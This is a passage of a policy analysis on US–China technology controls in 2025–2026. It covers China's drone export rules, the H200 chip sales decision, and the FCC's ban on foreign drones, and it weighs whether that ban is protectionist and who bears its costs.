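China tightened its formal controls on August 5, 2026, two weeks after the FCC proposed its "military-grade" rule. Its commerce ministry announced strict case-by-case review of exports to the United States of the drones, key components and related technology on its dual-use list. Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.* (2026) adds that these exports can no longer use simplified licensing. Case-by-case review lets Beijing reduce or restore supply without announcing a ban.

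A second set of rules, which took effect on November 18, applies to exports more generally. The rules require licences for certain drones, autopilots, engines and technologies, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). An equipment department of China's Central Military Commission helped issue them. Chen's *China updates UAV export controls* (2026) reports that the changes tighten controls on riskier items, such as some long-endurance drones and high-capacity sprayers, and ease exports of some common civilian products. Beijing's official reasons are national security and the dual-use nature of the goods. Like the FCC, Beijing treats some spraying drones as a security matter.

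SCSP suggests that the battery cutoff could encourage American companies to invest at home or find suppliers elsewhere. Opponents of US chip controls predict that Chinese companies will respond to those controls in the same way. Anyone who expects a cutoff to strengthen American battery makers should take seriously the possibility that chip controls strengthen Chinese chipmakers.

The two cases may still differ in how long it takes to develop other suppliers. Several countries can make batteries, so the main obstacles for drone makers are probably price and volume. Advanced chips need machines that very few companies know how to build. China can do harm quickly by restricting drone parts, but investment in other suppliers should weaken its control sooner than similar investment could weaken American control over chips.

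### Why the Entity List did less to DJI

Being on the Entity List does not seem to have slowed DJI much. SCSP's 2025 analysis cites estimates that DJI made 70 to 90 percent of the drones in commercial, government and consumer use in the United States. Setiwaldi reports that DJI's share of the global commercial market fell by 15 percent in 2021 and links this to the Commerce and Treasury measures. The Entity List might explain some of the fall, but the Treasury listing can hardly do so because it came only that December.

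DJI could have stricter licence terms than SMIC and still suffer less, most likely because it needs little that only Americans can supply. A small drone can fly with ordinary processors, cameras, radios and motors, many of which come from China or other countries. The listing covers only items subject to American export rules, which leaves out many foreign-made parts.

Chinese chip companies are in a worse position. According to Bresnick, they have to make AI chips with older tools, in a very inefficient process. The Entity List is not the only cause, because in 2022 the United States also restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. Listing a company works best when the company needs something it cannot get elsewhere.

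### The H200 decision and DJI

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Later that month, the FCC barred new DJI models. Critics see the two decisions as inconsistent.

After the H200 announcement but before the DJI deadline, DroneXL, which earns commissions on some sales through its links, concluded that "security risks become negotiable when they pay a dividend." It pointed out that on the day of the H200 announcement, the Justice Department had announced arrests over the smuggling of the same chips to China. It also quoted a warning from the House select committee on China that Beijing would use the chips to "strengthen military capabilities and totalitarian surveillance."

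The administration's defenders can reply that selling Nvidia chips to Chinese AI companies makes those companies rely on an American supplier, while buying DJI drones makes American police departments rely on a Chinese one. Huang (2026) argues similarly in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology.

They can also point to the conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January. It limits processing performance and memory speed, and it caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips, and meeting all these conditions does not guarantee approval.

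This is a coherent answer if the goal is to control who depends on whom, but it does not address the select committee's worry about what China would do with the chips. If the risk that civilian technology will reach the Chinese army justifies restricting drones, it should count even more against selling H200s, for which the evidence of military demand is better. Bresnick also doubts that the sales would keep China dependent, since it can use American chips while it builds up its own industry.

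Beijing has not cooperated with the plan either. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but in July 2026 the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's chip family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. But AsiaOne reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping and had no current plans to resume.

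The day before, as Trump was leaving for Asia, the Commerce Department had issued new restrictions. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes two main parts. Companies now need licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Data center operators also need licences to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had been using data centers in countries such as Malaysia to train their models. Controls on shipments to China could not stop this, because the chips never had to enter China.

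China called the rule "typical economic coercion," as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

Members of Congress are now pressing for tighter controls. At the December 3 hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut." The trade truce, under which both governments suspended some of their export controls, expires on January 10, 2027.

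## Is the drone ban protectionist?

The FCC's December 2025 ban on new foreign drone models is partly protectionist by the government's own account. The agencies behind it argued that foreign governments could use the drones to spy on Americans or attack them, and that imports weaken American drone makers. The second reason explains much of the ban's design, including why it covers drones from friendly countries. The government's treatment of DJI looks more like a security measure, though it has published little evidence about DJI's products.

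Critics who call the ban protectionist can mean any of three things:

- The government wanted to shelter American drone makers from competition.
- The ban shelters them, whatever the government wanted.
- The government has not shown that the drones are dangerous.

The ban's motive, its commercial effect and its security value are separate questions. Even if officials adopted a ban purely out of fear of spying, it would still send customers to Skydio. A ban might also keep out a dangerous product even if officials wrote it to help Skydio.

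Bode (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, makes all three charges. As evidence of motive, he points to drone investments by President Trump's sons. He links to a report about a company that hopes to sell drone interceptors to Gulf states, a different market from DJI's. The investments raise a fair question about conflicts of interest, but they cannot explain Section 1709, which Congress passed while Biden was president.

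DJI called the ban protectionist when the FCC announced it, but in court it argues mainly that the government broke the law and never examined its products. Police, farmers and other users complain mostly about what the ban will cost them. The Chinese government regularly accuses the US of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. That complaint is less credible now that China restricts its own drone exports on national security grounds.

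### The government's reasons and exemptions

The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) reproduces the interagency group's December 21 determination in full. The group warned that foreign countries could use drones to collect data, disable American fleets through software updates, or attack crowds at the World Cup and the Olympics. It also wrote that drones and their critical parts "must be produced in the United States" and that, to build a strong domestic industry, the country had to stop importing all new foreign models.

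The group's conclusion is broader than its legal concern, which was about laws in "certain foreign countries" that can force companies to hand over data or alter their products. China has such laws, but the group gave no reason to think that Switzerland or Japan does.

The exemptions also mix security with support for American industry. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026) gives the Pentagon's reasons for the first two. The Pentagon cleared the drones on its Blue UAS list because it had tested their cybersecurity, partly by trying to hack them. It also cleared products that meet the Buy American standard, meaning they are made in the United States and domestic parts account for more than 65 percent of the cost. It cleared these because they help build an American drone industry, and it did not require a security test.

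The Pentagon put an expiry date on the Blue UAS exemption so that it could reassess whether imports of these drones threatened the domestic industry. It was prepared to consider barring them for that reason, even though they had passed its security tests.

The third exemption, conditional approval, is for foreign-made products whose makers commit to moving production to the United States. By July 21, 2026, 15 companies had conditional approval for drones or parts, including Air6 Systems of Austria and ABZ Innovation of Hungary. That day, the Pentagon removed the end date from these approvals, according to an FCC notice (2026). A company now keeps its approval as long as it follows its "onshoring plan" and its products pass updated vetting. The head of the Pentagon's office for industrial base policy signed the decision. The Pentagon excluded DJI's equipment from all three exemptions.

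The table compares the ban with two imaginary rules, one that cares only about security and one that cares only about sheltering American producers.

| What the ban does | What a pure security rule would do | What a pure protectionist rule would do |
|---|---|---|
| Covers drones from every foreign country | Cover hostile countries, or drones that fail a test | Cover every foreign country |
| Gives harm to American drone makers as one reason | Give only spying, sabotage and similar threats | Give the same reason, or hide it |
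| Exempts products with enough American content | Test them like any other drone | Exempt them |
| Exempts foreign drones that pass Pentagon tests | Exempt them | Bar them |
| Exempts some foreign companies that agree to move production | Ignore where they plan to build | Exempt them, if the aim is American jobs |
| Exempts Chinese toy drones | Exempt them, if they are harmless | Bar them, unless no American company makes any |
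| Would bar DJI drones made in the United States | Bar them, if the company itself is the danger | Welcome the factory, unless the aim is to protect American-owned companies |
| Leaves most approved models on sale | Stop sales of the dangerous ones | Stop sales of all of them |

The ban is best understood as two rules that the FCC adopted on the same day. The rule for foreign drones in general is mostly industrial policy, though drones that pass a security test can be exempted. The rule for DJI and Autel looks more like a security measure. Wiley's *In Unexpected First of Its Kind Action* points out that DJI would stay barred even if it moved production to the United States or tried a joint venture or licensing deal with an American manufacturer. If the government only wanted more domestic drone production, it would let DJI build a factory in the United States. A Swiss drone maker therefore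 has a stronger case than DJI for calling the ban protectionist.

Supporters can defend covering every country on security grounds, because Chinese companies could get around a narrower rule by assembling drones elsewhere or hiding their origin. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Widens Drone Crackdown* (2026) describes such a case. Odyssey Robot told the FCC that it made its drone in California and that a Texas company assembled it. But a laboratory in Shenzhen had tested the drone, and the Texas company denied assembling it. The FCC revoked Odyssey's approvals on August 11.

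The case also shows that companies can lie about American production just as they can about production in Malaysia, so both rules that require American production and rules that allow foreign production need inspectors. If the FCC can check where a drone comes from, it has no security reason to demand that an Austrian company move its factory to the United States.

### The dispute over evidence

Section 1709 gave the government a year to decide whether DJI's equipment was dangerous. According to DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026), DJI invited five agencies to inspect its equipment, first in March 2025 and twice more that year, but none began a review. The FCC called the interagency group's work a "thorough review," but the group's determination did not name DJI. It referred only to the companies listed in Section 1709, and the evidence it cited about foreign drones was mostly general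 guidance and news reports.

DJI asked the FCC to reconsider on January 21, 2026. On February 20 it also petitioned the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. DJI's *Petition for Review of a Ruling of the Federal Communications Commission* (2026) argues that the FCC exceeded its authority, skipped legally required procedures, and violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process.

The government replied that DJI had sued too early. The FCC's *Respondents' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed on March 6, argues that the listing was not final while DJI's request for reconsideration was pending. It also argues that FCC staff had made the listing, and that courts may review only decisions by the commissioners.

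DJI answered in April that the ban had taken effect immediately, and that under the government's theory the FCC could avoid the courts forever by never answering the request. DJI's *Petitioners' Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) cites China Unicom, a state telecommunications company that waited almost three years for the FCC to rule on a similar request. DJI asked the court to put the case on hold for six months, a period that would have ended in autumn 2026. There is no sign that the court has ruled or that the FCC has answered.

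So far the lawsuit has been about timing, and nobody has had to prove anything about the drones. Even a win for DJI might not settle questions about the drones themselves, because a court that finds a procedural mistake can let the government correct it and make the same decision again.

The Pentagon filed its own opposition to DJI's request on April 6 and, DroneLife reports, cited national security risks and classified information. As with the redacted finding in the Section 1260H case, the government's best evidence may be secret. Although outsiders should not assume that no such evidence exists, they cannot treat a reference to secret evidence as proof.

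Another filing against DJI, posted online as *Petition for Reconsideration of Action in Rulemaking Proceeding*, accuses the company of ignoring documented security vulnerabilities in its products. These matter, especially to a police force or a power company. But nearly all connected devices have some, and a flaw that a hacker could exploit is not evidence that the manufacturer is spying.

### What security audits can show

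The main independent evidence in DJI's favor comes from two reviews, by Booz Allen Hamilton and FTI, which found no sign of data going to China. The drone services company PrecisionHawk commissioned the Booz Allen review, which covered three models, including two that DJI had built for government users. DJI hired FTI, which does not make FTI's findings wrong, but a company that pays for an audit can usually choose which products to submit.

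In 2020 the French security firm Synacktiv found that one of DJI's main Android apps could install updates from outside Google's app store. DJI said the feature was meant to replace hacked versions of the app. That may well be true, but it would also have let DJI put new code on customers' phones without Google's checks.

The main limit of any audit is that DJI can replace the tested software the next day. A cautious customer can keep the drone offline and delay updates until someone has checked them, but most hobbyists would not bother.

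The third charge is therefore right about the public record. The government has not shown that DJI drones spy on Americans, and it apparently did not examine them in the year Congress gave it to do so. The government's better argument is about what DJI could do in the future, which testing today's drones could not refute.

### Who pays

DJI told the court that it could lose more than $1.5 billion in 2026. About $860 million of this would come from 25 new models that it could not sell in the United States. The other $700 million would come from five drones and nine other devices that the FCC had already approved. The FCC let most approved models stay on sale but withdrew approvals granted in the 30 days before the ban. According to Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*, the FCC did not announce which approvals it had withdrawn.

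These estimates come from DJI and measure its lost sales, not the harm to its customers. A fire department that buys an older DJI model, or a Skydio, loses only the difference in price and quality. Bode calls DJI's drones "better, cheaper, and more popular," and DJI's market share suggests that most buyers agree. After Florida stopped its public agencies from using DJI drones in 2023, the legislature set aside $25 million to help them buy replacements.

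In a Pilot Institute survey of 8,000 certified commercial pilots, about 43 percent expected the ban to have an "extremely negative" or potentially business-ending effect on their operations. The figure comes from Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that credits Scientific American. The pilots were only predicting losses, and they can still buy most of the DJI models they had before.

The July 2026 proposal on "military-grade" drones would hurt users more because it would end sales of approved models. Inside Unmanned Systems notes that thermal cameras are standard on public safety drones. The proposal also covers the docking stations from which some police forces send drones to emergency calls.

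Under a ban, farmers would lose access to most new foreign spraying drones. Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026) repeats DJI's claim that it contributed $515 million to American agriculture in 2023. Even if that figure is accurate, a ban would cost farmers less than that, because they could keep the drones they have, buy exempt ones, or spray from tractors and planes.

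### What American drone makers have gained

According to a July fact sheet from the FCC (2026), the months since the ban have brought more than $4 billion in investment in US-based drone companies and their suppliers, and thousands of new jobs. It is unclear how much of this the ban caused. The examples in the FCC's July proposal include $600 million for Zipline, which makes delivery drones, and a new plant for Anduril's combat drones. Neither company competes much with DJI. Zipline announced its funding only a month after the ban, and investors usually take longer than that to agree on such a deal.

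Skydio is a better example. It competes with DJI for police and industrial customers, and in April 2026 it promised to spend $3.5 billion on expanding American manufacturing, so it evidently expects to sell many more drones.

Skydio and other American manufacturers have lobbied for restrictions on Chinese drones. This shows that they expected to benefit, but not that Congress or the FCC acted to help them, since companies also lobby for policies that officials already favor. Skydio did not fully endorse the "military-grade" proposal, which suggests that the government is not simply doing what Skydio wants. Hobbyists get little from the new investment. Skydio stopped selling consumer drones in 2023, so the ban protects a consumer market that the leading American company had already left.

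The FCC (2026) itself treats the sheltering effect as a benefit. In the July proposal, it expects "substantial investment in domestic production, given the loss of foreign-produced supply," but tentatively concludes that the rule would have no substantial economic impact. These claims are hard to reconcile. Investors would be putting a lot of money into American factories because many customers who would have chosen foreign drones could no longer buy them.

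### The industrial-base defense

Defenders of the ban can admit that it shelters American companies and argue that this is good. The war in Ukraine has shown that armies use small drones in huge numbers. A country cannot build the factories quickly when a war starts, and factories that depend only on Pentagon orders in peacetime may be too small to meet wartime demand. If DJI has nearly all the civilian customers, American companies have little chance to grow.

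Supporters of the ban argue that dependence on Chinese drones and parts is dangerous even if DJI has never spied on anyone. In a public comment to the FCC, the FDD (2026) wrote that China's control over the supply of batteries and motors gives it leverage over the whole American drone industry, and cited the cutoff of Skydio's battery supply. In a crisis, Beijing could also stop supplying spare parts and updates for the DJI drones that American police already fly.

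Finally, the ban's defenders say that Chinese subsidies had distorted the market long before the FCC acted, so the ban did not interrupt fair competition. DJI has received state subsidies, though nobody outside the company seems to know how much they helped. But American trade law already has a more precise remedy in countervailing duties, tariffs that the Commerce Department sets to offset a foreign subsidy. A duty would make DJI's drones more expensive without removing them from the market, and it would not affect a Swiss company that never received Chinese money.

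The arguments about capacity and dependence are stronger and give good reasons to want American drone factories, but it is less clear why fire departments and farmers should pay for them. The government could subsidize the factories or order more drones itself, which would spread the cost across all taxpayers and make it visible in the budget. Defenders of the ban can reply that Congress might cut a subsidy at any time, while a ban gives investors more confidence that they will still have customers in ten years. This is probably the best case for a ban, though the FCC's changing exemptions weaken it.

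Imports from allies would also reduce dependence on China. FDD supports using the Covered List to keep out dangerous drones, but it also wants the FCC to help foreign drones that are secure reach the American market. Allied factories would be less useful in a war that cut shipping routes, so some domestic production would still be worth paying for.

The defense needs a limit, because it could justify barring many imports. Phones, laptops and cars all collect data and accept remote updates, and an army might want the factories that make them. The FCC already went beyond drones on March 23, 2026, when it added all foreign-made routers to the Covered List. As with drones, some companies received conditional approvals, including Nokia of Finland.

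One reasonable limit would be to restrict a product for industrial reasons only if the military needs it in large numbers and a hostile country controls most of the supply. Small drones from China meet both conditions, as do the Chinese batteries and motors inside them. A French drone with no Chinese parts does not meet the second, and its maker should not have to promise to move to America. In January, however, the Pentagon told manufacturers to expect the American-content requirement to keep rising above 65 percent.
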